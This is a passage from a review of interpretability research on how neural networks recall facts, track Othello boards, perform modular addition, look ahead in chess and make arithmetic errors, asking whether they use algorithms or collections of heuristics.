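- **Relation heads** raise many answers of the right type, whoever or whatever the subject is. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the strongest of these heads puts "territory" first and ranks "England" and "Netherlands" above "France".
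- **Mixed heads** do both jobs. They read the right answer from the subject and a range of suitable answers from the relation.
- **MLP layers** at the last position also raise answers of the right type, without favouring the right one.

Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit (measured relative to the average token), relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares exclude several components that lower that logit.

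Chughtai and colleagues also removed each mechanism's direct contribution to the logits and measured how much the loss increased. Loss is higher when the model gives the right answer less probability. They removed only the direct contribution because other components tend to compensate when a whole component is missing. The table shows three of the relations.

| Relation | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLP layers |
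|---|---|---|---|---|
| is in the country of | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| plays the sport of | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

Every removal did some damage, but the amount varied widely, so the four shares of the logit are averages over very different cases. For sports, the subject heads add little beyond what the mixed heads already provide.

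### Adding up the votes for Italy

The next table uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of" as an example. The numbers are illustrative, except those in the row for Italy, which follow the average shares that Chughtai and colleagues measured.

| Candidate | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Italy** | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.0 | **9.9** |
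| Rome | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| France | 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Spain | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 6.9 |

On their own, the subject heads would produce "Rome", and the relation heads or the MLP layers would produce "France". "Italy" scores highest overall because it is the only candidate with support in every column. Its lead over "Rome" comes mostly from the relation heads and MLP layers, and its lead over "France" comes from the subject and mixed heads.

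On their own, the mixed heads rank Italy first, but by only 1.1 logits over Rome, which is a probability ratio of about 3 to 1. The full sum puts Italy 2.7 logits ahead of France, or about 15 to 1. Among these four candidates, Italy's probability rises from 55% with the mixed heads alone to 89% with the full sum.

Pythia's real outputs show the same pattern. For this prompt, it ranks "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. In one mixed head, the contribution from "Colosseum" raises the logits of "Italy" and "Italian" almost equally, by 0.960 and 0.954. The contribution from the relation adds 0.304 and 0.232, which widens the gap between them.

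Chughtai and colleagues call this the additive motif. In this motif, several components each raise the right answer's score, their outputs differ in kind, and their contributions coincide on the right answer even if some components alone would score another answer highest. The researchers suggest that models tend to use this arrangement because several shallow circuits need fewer consecutive steps than one deep circuit, and because slightly raising the scores of wrong answers does little harm once the right answer has a large lead. That explanation is speculative. The arrangement fits the definition of a bag of heuristics, although the paper predates the phrase.

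The four categories are less certain than the finding that the contributions add together. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary around mixed heads is fuzzy and that their dataset is small, and they favoured common answers such as sports and countries. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, one relation head did boost the correct sport for each athlete over other sports. This effect disappeared when the researchers blocked the relation's tokens from attending to the name, so facts about the athlete had already moved to the word "sport" before the head attended to it. Larger models may combine subject and relation earlier, making their contributions less independent.

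The mechanism also suggests why models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Training on "A is B" strengthens the enrichment of A and the heads that read B from it, but neither helps a model recall A from B. Chughtai and colleagues describe their evidence for this explanation as indirect.

### An attempt to read the table

Subject heads can read "basketball" from Michael Jordan's vector only because earlier layers put it there. *Fact Finding*, a series of posts by Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (December 2023), reports an attempt to explain that earlier step neuron by neuron. They chose 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football and whose sport Pythia-2.8B predicts with more than 50% probability. Names were a useful test because a first name or surname alone usually doesn't identify a person.

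They first reduced the model to the parts that matter for this task:

1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the tokens of the name together at its last token. For names of two tokens, the result is close to a plain sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname.
2. The MLP layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport.
3. Attention heads, chiefly head 20 in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

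Replacing the third step with a linear classifier, built from that head's weights and the stored vectors for the three sports, kept accuracy at 98%. Also removing the rest of the prompt and the attention from layer 2 onwards gave 85% accuracy with the MLPs up to layer 6, and up to 94% with more layers. The text before the name hardly mattered, so the model looks up an athlete's sport even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

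That left the question of how the remaining five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, get from the sum of a first and last name to a sport. A neuron that only adds up evidence from each name cannot do this, because if it fires for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also fire for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Claude 3.5 Haiku needs lookup features for pairs of digits for the same reason.

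### Two explanations that failed

The Google DeepMind team tested two simple explanations of the lookup. In the first, single-step detokenization, many neurons each directly detect a combination such as "Michael" and "Jordan" and then write out everything the model knows about that person. All three predictions of this explanation failed: that the five layers work in parallel, that the same neurons support every fact about a person, and that the neurons that affect the answer detect the combination themselves.

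- Cutting the connections between the MLP layers damaged performance, especially the connections from layer 2, so later layers build on earlier ones.
- The researchers ablated neurons one at a time and compared the effects on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. The one exception was a moderate correlation between the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympic Games, perhaps because both are years.
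- They measured how far each neuron responds to the combination beyond its response to the separate names.

The third test used the quantity

$$E(M,J)-E(\bar M,J)-E(M,\bar J)+E(\bar M,\bar J)$$

where $E$ is the neuron's average activation, $M$ and $J$ stand for "Michael" and "Jordan", and a bar means any other name. The result is zero if the neuron simply adds the two names' contributions and positive if it needs both. For the typical neuron with a direct effect on the answer, only about 23% of this quantity came from the neuron's own activation function. The rest was already in its input, so earlier neurons had detected the combination.

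In the second explanation, hash and lookup, the first layers convert each name into a scrambled code unlike that of any other name, even one with the same surname. Later layers then match the codes to facts. If the first layers only scrambled names, their outputs should contain no usable information about sport. But the accuracy of a probe for sport rose fairly smoothly through all the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The early layers should also treat famous and invented names alike, but their outputs were larger for known names. In favour of the explanation, the MLP layers removed 60–70% of the additive structure of the names.

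The team concluded that the strict version is false but a partial version may be true. The partial version is very hard to test because almost any mixture of scrambling and lookup would fit these results.

The researchers found one neuron with a clear role. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, neuron 6045 in layer 5 is more active for the baseball player 89% of the time. Ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies a "plays baseball" signal written by earlier layers. When the researchers removed that signal from its input, it still separated the players 83% of the time, so it also seems to do some of the lookup. It is active in unrelated text too, such as the word "External" in "External Links" on Wikipedia. The rest of the computation remained diffuse, and the researchers thought they had mostly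 failed in their ambitious goal of reverse-engineering it.

### Recall in newer models

Later work supports the broad outline but suggests that retrieval is more scattered. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest sets of layers that can retrieve a fact in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", their method works as follows:

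1. Find the earliest layer after which the model still answers "German" when the vectors for the name are frozen.
2. Run the same prompt with "Bill Gates" and save the activations at the name.
3. Feed Merkel's starting vectors directly into a later layer, and fill the skipped layers with the activations for Gates. If the answer is still "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary.
4. Skip as many layers as possible, then repeat from the layer reached.

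In the illustrated example, the search stops first at layer 4 and then at layer 8. For most facts, retrieval ended in the early to middle layers, as Geva and colleagues had found. It also needed several layers, often with gaps between them, which fits the failure of the single-step explanation in *Fact Finding*. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers, deeper and longer than the first.

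The alternatives show that the model has more than one way to reach "German", but the method gives layers unusual inputs. Layer 4, for example, normally receives a vector that layers 1 to 3 have processed. The search therefore finds what the layers can do, which may differ from what they ordinarily do. Even so, this redundancy would explain the old puzzle of why researchers can often change a fact most effectively at a layer other than the one where it seems to be stored. Hochman and colleagues suggest that such edits interrupt a necessary step without changing the layer that stores the fact.

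Early MLP layers may not play this role in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role for GPT-style models but finds that in Qwen models the associations lie more in attention than in the MLPs. Hochman and colleagues' results for Qwen3 cannot show whether this is right, because each step in their paths is a whole layer, which includes both attention and MLP. For spoken questions, *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) finds weaker but detectable signs that facts are located in a particular part of the model.

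The evidence from Pythia, Llama and Qwen suggests that models spread fact recall over several layers, and in Pythia different facts about the same person depend on different neurons. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) still uses a simpler, idealised account, in which a "Michael Jordan" feature becomes active in one MLP and its output weights add his facts to the residual stream. This account describes the effect of enrichment well.

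### Why arbitrary facts cannot be compressed

After failing to decode the lookup, the Google DeepMind team asked whether it contained anything to decode. They define a pure memorisation task as one in which known examples do not help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing LeBron James's team tells you very little about Donovan Mitchell's.

They distinguish features specific to one example, such as "is Michael Jordan", from features that many examples share, such as "first name is George". In a pure memorisation task, no shared feature available before the lookup helps to predict the answer, because if one did, the task would allow some generalisation. The intermediate steps of the lookup can therefore contain only irrelevant shared features or arbitrary mixtures of individual examples. A neuron might respond with strength 3 to LeBron James, 1 to Aaron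 Judge and some other value to each of the other athletes, and the shortest exact description of that neuron is the full list of its responses. The network adds up the responses of many such neurons, and training adjusts them until the sum is right for every athlete.

A counting argument leads to the same conclusion about length. If 1,500 athletes each play one of three sports, there are $3^{1500}$ possible tables. If the sports are also equally common and unrelated to the names, picking one table takes $1{,}500\times\log_2 3$, or about 2,380 bits, and any method of recalling the sports must store those bits in some form. By contrast, a few lines of column addition generate all half a million entries in a table of sums up to 1,000. A shorter method therefore exists for a model that adds with thousands of loose rules, but not for one that memorises athletes' sports.

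Networks built by hand can come close to this minimum. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, construct MLPs that store chosen facts, where most earlier work dissected trained models. Hazy Research's *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025) reports that, when the vectors for the answers are well spread out, the number of parameters grows in proportion to

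$$|K|\log|V|$$

where $|K|$ is the number of facts and $|V|$ is the number of possible answers. This is the same rate of growth as in the counting argument. The construction shows that an MLP can store facts this efficiently, not that language models do.

Some evidence also suggests that trained models have limited storage. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well models recall scholarly references and fitted an S-shaped curve based on model size and how often a topic occurs in the training data. The curve explained about 60% of the variation across 16 models. Larger models mainly improved on smaller ones by recalling less-cited work. The fit alone cannot distinguish limited storage from a need to see each fact several times in training, because either would produce this pattern.

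The compression argument has two limits. First, it restricts how short a description of the table can be, but the description could still be readable. A network with one neuron per athlete would have a long, clear description, though it would waste neurons. Second, the argument applies fully only to facts with no pattern. Sports have some pattern, because a surname alone predicts an athlete's sport better than guessing, and a name's cultural origin may help too. The team compares such cases to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be memorised. Researchers can look for the rule inside the network, but they can expect only a list of the exceptions.

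Chughtai and colleagues described the last step of recall briefly, using four mechanisms, but the table that supplies facts about the subject has no short description. Whether a short description counts as an explanation is a separate question.

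## Small networks trained on tasks with known rules

When a general-purpose model relies on heuristics, researchers cannot easily tell whether training could have produced a more systematic method, because they did not choose the training text and do not know which other methods the network could have learned. Some researchers therefore train a small network on one task whose rules they can write down. They control every training example and can compute the right answer for any input, so they can recognise a shortcut by the inputs on which it fails.

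### Reading a board from a list of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. It has eight layers and about 25 million parameters, and it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its training data did not include the board or the rules. Since the moves were random, the best prediction spreads probability evenly over all legal moves.

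The network's top prediction is an illegal move in only about one in 10,000 positions, and memorised positions cannot explain this accuracy. Its 20 million training games, of at most 60 moves each, contain at most 1.2 billion positions, while *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (2017) puts the number of legal positions at about 10²⁸.

A conventional program would replay the game to get the current board, then check each empty square for a line of trapped discs. OthelloGPT also represents the board internally. Li and colleagues needed non-linear probes to read it, because linear probes for black, white and empty squares reached only about 75% accuracy. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that those linear probes failed because the network stores whether a disc belongs to the player about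 to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes trained on that distinction reached 99.6% accuracy.

The network also uses this board. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream to make the network treat one disc as the other colour. They then compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 when they changed nothing.

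In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) found that one network can use this board for more than one game. They trained networks on pairs of Othello variants, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. A probe fitted to standard Othello could be used to change the network's predictions in the other variant almost as well as a probe fitted to that variant. When the second game had the same rules but scrambled names for the squares, a single rotation mapped the network's internal board for that game onto its board for the original.

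These results show that OthelloGPT keeps track of the game's state, but not how it computes that state or uses it to determine which moves are legal.

### The rule for A4

The 2024 report that introduced the phrase "bag of heuristics" addressed both questions. Its best-documented example concerns four squares in a line, A4, B4, C4 and D4, starting at the edge of the board. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study written for that report, started from one game in which the network had not determined the owner of C4 after its first layer but had determined it correctly after its second.

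The researcher traced the change to neuron 421 in the second layer. When A4 has just been played, this neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning the colour of the player who has just moved. This is often right, because a disc at A4 often captures discs along this line. But A4 can also capture discs along the edge or a diagonal and leave B4 and C4 as they were. The researcher therefore checked what the neuron did when A4 was played in 50 games.

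| Squares B4 and C4 after A4 is played | Games | Neuron 421 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are "theirs" | 37 | Fires | Yes |
| At least one is empty | 6 | Stays silent | Yes |
| Both are filled, but at least one is "mine" | 7 | Fires | No |

The neuron's rule is thus "if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are filled, mark B4, C4 and D4 as theirs". The rule depends on whether the squares are filled, which is easy to read off the list of moves, and not on who owns them. In six of the seven games where the neuron misfired, the network settled on the right owner only in the fourth or fifth layer.

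The researcher also found how the network checks B4. Three attention heads in the first layer bring in information about whether B4 has already been played. If it has not, neuron 377 in that layer fires and suppresses neuron 421. The researcher did not trace the mechanism for C4.

This account of a heuristic is unusually complete, but it covers little of the computation. Neuron 421 supplied about 37% of the push that settled C4 in the original game, and the move at A4 accounted for about 60% of the neuron's activation, so the rule explains about 22% of the network's change on C4. Two other neurons that push squares in the same line supplied another 30%.

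The rule also applies only to this part of the board. The same pattern shifted one square along the edge needs other neurons, whereas a programmer would write the check once and apply it to every square. Empty squares are simpler to track. A filled square never becomes empty again, so the network only needs to know whether each move has appeared. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a companion note, finds that the network records the square just played directly from the token, and that first-layer attention heads pass this on to later moves. Nanda and colleagues likewise found that after the first attention layer a probe could tell empty squares from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy. The 2024 report proposed a large collection of local rules for ownership, which, by contrast, can change many times.

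Its other evidence for such a collection was indirect. The network's internal estimate of a square's owner often moved back and forth between layers, as one would expect if many unreliable rules were adding and subtracting support. The researchers could not rule out a succinct algorithm running alongside the rules, but their best guess was that the network had only the rules.

### Neurons for legal moves

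The 2024 report has broader evidence about the second half of the task, choosing legal moves once the board is known. A move is legal if at least one line from its square has one or more opposing discs followed by one of the player's own. The team counted 1,036 such patterns and looked for neurons that detect them.

That number follows from a short calculation. In a line of *m* squares, a pattern is fixed by where the new disc goes and where the player's own disc lies, at least two squares away. Since either end can hold the new disc, each line contributes

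$$(m-1)(m-2)$$

patterns. The 16 rows and columns contribute 42 each, or 672, and the diagonals contribute 364. The total includes 76 patterns for the four central squares, which nobody can play because they are filled from the start.

Each of 610 neurons picked out a group of patterns for a single move almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99. This score is high only if a neuron fires on nearly all the boards it should and on few others. Neurons of this kind in layers 4 to 6, counting from 0, covered 75.2% of the patterns, and a looser standard raised coverage to 90.6%. If the 90.6% is a share of all 1,036 patterns, the neurons covered nearly every pattern that can arise in play.

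Like the arithmetic neurons of Nikankin and colleagues, these Othello neurons each support an answer under a recognisable condition, but their labels fit much more closely. Researchers know from Othello's rules which patterns to look for, while those studying Llama had to guess the categories.

The causal evidence was weaker. Ablating a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, although it barely affected other moves. Ablating pattern neurons in the last layer instead raised the probability of the move by 15%. The team suggested that these last-layer neurons even out the probabilities, since training rewards a uniform spread over legal moves.

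In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict each neuron's activation. A tree of at most four questions explained over 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Some of the remaining neurons may follow rules that need more than four questions, and others may take part in computations with no such rule. Two members of the 2024 team co-wrote this paper, so it is more a continuation than an independent check.

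Replacing the well-explained neurons with their trees left the network's legal-move predictions mostly intact, while replacing them with their average activations damaged the predictions badly. Singh and colleagues then tested particular rules. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal and ablated the neurons whose trees responded to one of them. If the trees were right, this should harm the network's prediction of the move much more when that pattern makes it legal than when the other pattern does.

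| Effect on the move's square, average over 60 squares | Targeted pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in logit | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Share of cases where probability fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% |

The ablation has roughly twice the effect on the targeted pattern by the first two measures and four times by the strictest. Excluding the central 16 squares raises the strictest ratio to about ten, which seems to be where the paper's headline figure of a 5- to 10-fold difference comes from. I put more weight on the twofold difference because it describes typical cases. With the neurons removed, 99.4% of the network's predictions were still accurate, so it has other ways of recognising these moves.

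### A failed test of the flipping rules

Pattern neurons explain how OthelloGPT uses its internal representation of the board. In *Exploring How OthelloGPT Computes Its World Model*, Maar (2025) tested whether equally interpretable neurons help build that representation. Some neurons seemed to follow rules such as "if one disc must be flipped in this direction before reaching a disc at C2, flip it". Maar matched neurons to many rules of this form. For each move, he kept only the neurons whose rules applied, set the others to their average activations, and checked whether the right discs still flipped.

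They mostly did not. The result was no better than replacing every neuron, except in later layers, where many neurons matched some rule and so were left intact. Maar calls this mild evidence against the claim that individual neurons implement interpretable rules. He also notes that he tried only one family of rules, that his criterion for matching neurons was probably too loose, and that his code may contain an error, since he checked only one example thoroughly.

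The failure is evidence against a version of the theory in which a few exact rules apply to each move and the rest of the network can be ignored. It is weaker evidence against a bag of heuristics, because neuron 421 is sometimes wrong and other neurons have to outweigh it. A test that removes those other neurons could fail even if the network consists entirely of rules.

Maar also found that many attention heads attend only to moves by one player, and that most give recent moves more weight. He proposes that they copy each disc's colour from earlier positions, with extra weight on moves where the disc changed colour, so that the MLP layers only have to update the board for the latest move. This account predicted 82% of the colours that a probe read from the attention layers' output, so it is a rough approximation. There is good evidence that the network uses local rules to choose moves, but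 the evidence that it uses them to reconstruct the board is thin and rests largely on one worked example.

Late in the game, the network may predict legal moves without first working out the whole board. In positions from about move 30 onwards, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. As the board fills up, each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler cue may be enough. Changing the internal board still changed the predictions in these positions, which suggests that the network uses both the board and a simpler cue.

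### Whether eight layers could do better

Some readers of the 2024 report replied that a collection of rules may be close to the best this architecture can do. Replaying a game is sequential, because which discs a move flips depends on earlier flips. A transformer processes all the moves at once, and each layer can use only the output of earlier layers. If the network finishes the board for move 19 in layer 5, the computation for move 20 can use that board only from layer 6 onwards, by which point it should already have finished its own board. Nanda and colleagues point out that replaying the game step by step would need as many layers as the game has moves, up to 60. OthelloGPT has eight, so it has to work from unfinished boards, and rules that are usually right are one way to do that.

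Another reply was that an algorithm run in parallel can look like a set of unrelated rules. For example, a program that checks every square with a loop becomes a large set of separate local checks. On this view, the set still counts as an algorithm if a short description generates all of it.

The pattern neurons come close to meeting that condition, since two nested loops generate all 1,036 patterns. Neuron 421 falls short because it ignores who owns B4 and C4, which a correct check would include. The network may therefore choose legal moves by a parallel form of the textbook procedure, but the way it reconstructs the board looks more like guesswork that later layers correct. Nobody has shown that eight layers could not hold a neater method, so the claim that the rules are near-optimal remains a conjecture. The 2024 team's suggestion that a smaller network might be forced to learn a real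 algorithm is also a conjecture.

### Networks that learn modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. With 59 as that number, 50 + 20 gives 11. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums, so a small network can memorise all of them. Researchers can test whether a network has learned the rule by withholding some sums during training. A network that has only memorised the training sums will do no better than chance on the withheld ones.

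*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the sums modulo 113. The network soon got every training sum right but failed on the others. Much later it became accurate on those too, a delayed generalisation called grokking. The final network used the Clock algorithm, which adds numbers as angles on several circles. Although test accuracy rose suddenly, the researchers found that this mechanism had grown gradually while the network still seemed only to be memorising. The memorised answers faded after the mechanism had formed.

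This is the clearest case of a network moving from lookup to a general method, and more recent work has almost completely isolated such a method. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sums modulo 59 in which either number could be replaced by a letter, as in "c = 1, c + 3". They withheld about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form, and the network solved 99.4% of a test set built from those pairs.

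The second attention layer finds the two numbers, whether the prompt gives them directly or through letters, and adds their vectors. One MLP layer turns the total into the answer. When Exoo and colleagues ran this last part alone on every pair of numbers, it was right 99.94% of the time. The inputs to its neurons closely matched a sum of two cosines, one for each number, as expected of a solution that uses circles. The detailed analysis covers a single training run, but it gives an example of a compact mechanism, in which a few components and a short formula leave almost nothing unexplained.

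### The Pizza and the Clock

Even on this task, networks do not always learn the same method. Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks use a different trigonometric solution. The Clock multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers. The Pizza first adds them:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta_a\\ \sin\theta_a\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta_b\\ \sin\theta_b\end{pmatrix}=2\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\\ \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

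The result points halfway between the two numbers, so the network has to double that angle to get the answer. On an ordinary clock face, 3 and 7 lie at 90° and 210°. The sum of their vectors points to 150°, and doubling this angle gives 300°, or 10 o'clock.

In the Pizza method, the factor $\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}$ shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, and for 3 and 9 the vectors cancel completely. The network therefore gets a strong signal for some pairs and almost none for others, and it needs circles with other periods to handle the pairs with weak signals. The Clock's signal does not depend on the distance between the numbers, so researchers can tell the two methods apart by checking how a network's confidence varies with that distance.

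Zhong and colleagues varied how freely a network's attention could weight the two numbers. Networks with ordinary attention tended to use the Clock. Networks whose attention always weighted the two numbers equally, and so could only add their vectors, tended to use the Pizza. Some networks ran several methods in parallel. So even when a task has a short solution, correct answers on every input don't show which method a network uses.

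McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these differences are superficial and that all the networks use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact version, for example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 together identify any number below 15. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and only the correct answer is in every set. The number of groups needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

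As with Llama's circles, no single group is enough to identify the answer, but every group follows the same formula with a different period. Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description includes.

### Looking ahead in chess

Chess offers a sharper contrast between heuristics and a procedure, because its textbook procedure is search, which means trying a move, considering the replies and comparing the outcomes. Memorisation is infeasible. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters on 10 million games with evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish 16, and the largest predicted the value of moves on new boards quite accurately. That accuracy could come from a large number of learned patterns or from some form of look-ahead inside the network.

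Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, searched for signs of look-ahead in the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. They studied the network without the separate search program that Leela normally combines with it. To avoid positions that simple patterns could handle, they used puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one did not.

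Patching activations on individual squares in the chess network Leela showed that the square of a move the player would make later in the best line was unusually important for choosing the first move. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. A probe could also predict the player's best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line.

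This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them. It does not show a general search, because the puzzles favour forced sequences and a network could recognise a familiar sequence as a whole. It also does not rule out heuristics, which probably still determine which lines of play the network evaluates. It does show that a fixed number of layers can represent more than evaluations of the current position.

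### What favours a clean solution

Researchers have tested several conditions that might push a network towards one general method, but mostly on modular addition.

| Condition | What experiments show | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs seen in training | Exoo and colleagues' network needed about 25% of the pairs to generalise to all | Othello's vast number of positions favours local rules |
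| Choice of examples | Networks trained on random and on championship Othello games behave differently | Which difference between the two sets of games matters |
| Training time and regularisation | Modular-addition networks can find a general method long after memorising | Longer training would replace Othello's rules with a shorter method |
| Architecture | Fixed attention favours the Pizza over the Clock | A smaller or recurrent network would learn Othello more cleanly |

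The size of the input space can matter in two opposite ways. A small table is easy to memorise, so something in training has to push the network beyond memorisation. In the grokking experiments, this was weight decay, a form of regularisation that keeps pulling the weights towards zero and so gradually favours solutions that need smaller weights. Othello has too many positions to memorise, but a local rule such as the one for A4 improves predictions immediately, and each further rule improves them a little more. Training may therefore never have to replace these rules. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing only the size of the board.

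Vafa and colleagues compared networks trained on different sets of games, and *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises their results. A network trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. The comparison can't separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its variety, because Li and colleagues had only about 140,000 championship games against millions of random ones, and expert games are also far less varied.

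Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that even a one-layer network encodes the Othello board linearly, but only deeper networks use that board to predict moves. A probe on the shallow network would therefore find a board that plays no part in its predictions. A network that is too shallow may also rely on cruder cues instead of a cleaner algorithm, which limits the case for studying small networks.

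Outside modular addition, the effect of training time has received the least attention. One reader of the 2024 report proposed training a narrower Othello network on a small, highly varied set of games to see whether it would grok. If a rule that works anywhere on the board replaced the rule for A4, the bag of heuristics would look like a stage in training. If the A4 rule persisted, that would strengthen the argument that eight layers leave room for little besides heuristics.

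## What errors and training histories reveal

Researchers cannot choose a general-purpose model's training text as they can for an Othello network, but they can study its mistakes and, for some models, the checkpoints that developers save during training. Mistakes are informative because an algorithm, a lookup table and a bag of heuristics should fail on different problems. A correct program for column addition never fails, and a faulty one fails at an identifiable step. If it drops carries, it gets 47 + 38 wrong but 41 + 38 right. A lookup table fails on missing entries, however easy the sum. A bag of heuristics should fail unevenly, on sums where its rules give the right answer little more support than wrong ones.

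### Right and wrong answers in Llama3-8B

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that most of Llama3-8B's errors on sums occur because its heuristic neurons support the correct answer too weakly, not because too few of them have labels that fit the sum. Neurons with fitting labels may fail to fire, or may raise the correct answer's logit too little. The researchers compared 50 random prompts that the model had solved with 50 that it had not. The failed prompts had more neurons with fitting labels on average, the opposite of what a shortage would predict. The heuristic neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly higher for the solved prompts.

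This is weak evidence for a bag of heuristics. The sample and the difference are both small. The comparison also covers only support for the correct answer, while a model's choice depends on support for the other candidates too. Strong support for 158 does not help if 148 has more. Almost any account would predict the result, because these neurons supply much of the answer's logit. Even if they only read out a sum that earlier layers had computed, they would support the correct answer less whenever those layers had made a mistake.

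The mix of operators could matter too. Llama3-8B fails on 16% of multiplications and 8% of divisions but only 3% of additions. Unless the researchers balanced the sample, the wrong prompts contained proportionally more multiplications and divisions, for which neurons may push less strongly anyway. A wrong answer also doesn't show that the arithmetic failed, since Llama-3.1-8B can compute a sum correctly and still answer a question about months incorrectly. A stronger test would be to predict which sums a model will get wrong before running it.

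### Carries that depend on the next column but one

*The Lookahead Limitation* reports a test of this kind. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write numbers one digit at a time from the left, so they have to choose the first digit of 147 + 255 before they have written anything that depends on the carries. The researchers propose that the models look only one column ahead. If the digits in that column add up to $t$ and there are $k$ numbers, the column receives a carry of at most $c_{\max}=\lfloor 9k/10\rfloor$. The proposed rule picks at random between

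$$\left\lfloor\frac{t}{10}\right\rfloor\quad\text{and}\quad\left\lfloor\frac{t+c_{\max}}{10}\right\rfloor$$

With two numbers, the options differ only when the tens digits add up to 9 ($t=9$). For 147 + 293, they add up to 13, so there is a carry either way. For 147 + 255, they add up to 9, and the rule in effect picks 3 or 4 as the first digit at random, with equal probability.

The researchers wrote 100 sums for each of five situations:

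| Situation | Example | Tens digits add up to | Does the rule settle the first digit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 5 | Yes |
| Carry into the tens only | 236 + 125 = 361 | 5 | Yes |
| Carry out of the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 11 | Yes |
| Carry from the units through the tens | 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | No |
| No carry, but the tens add up to 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | No |

Both models usually got the first digit right in the three situations where the rule determines it and did poorly in the other two. Consistent with this, while the models were producing the first digit, a probe recovered the answer's last digit less than 24% of the time at every layer.

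The researchers also calculate that the rule should get the first digit right in 97.4% of two-number sums, close to Gemma's 97.1% and Mistral's 94.6%, but they treat the 19 possible values of $t$ as equally likely. The most common value is 9, since 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to it, so the rule should score about 95%. Gemma and, when the prompt includes a solved example, Mistral (97.5%) both do better than that, so the models may get some information from digits further to the right. Where the errors occur is better evidence for the rule than how often they occur.

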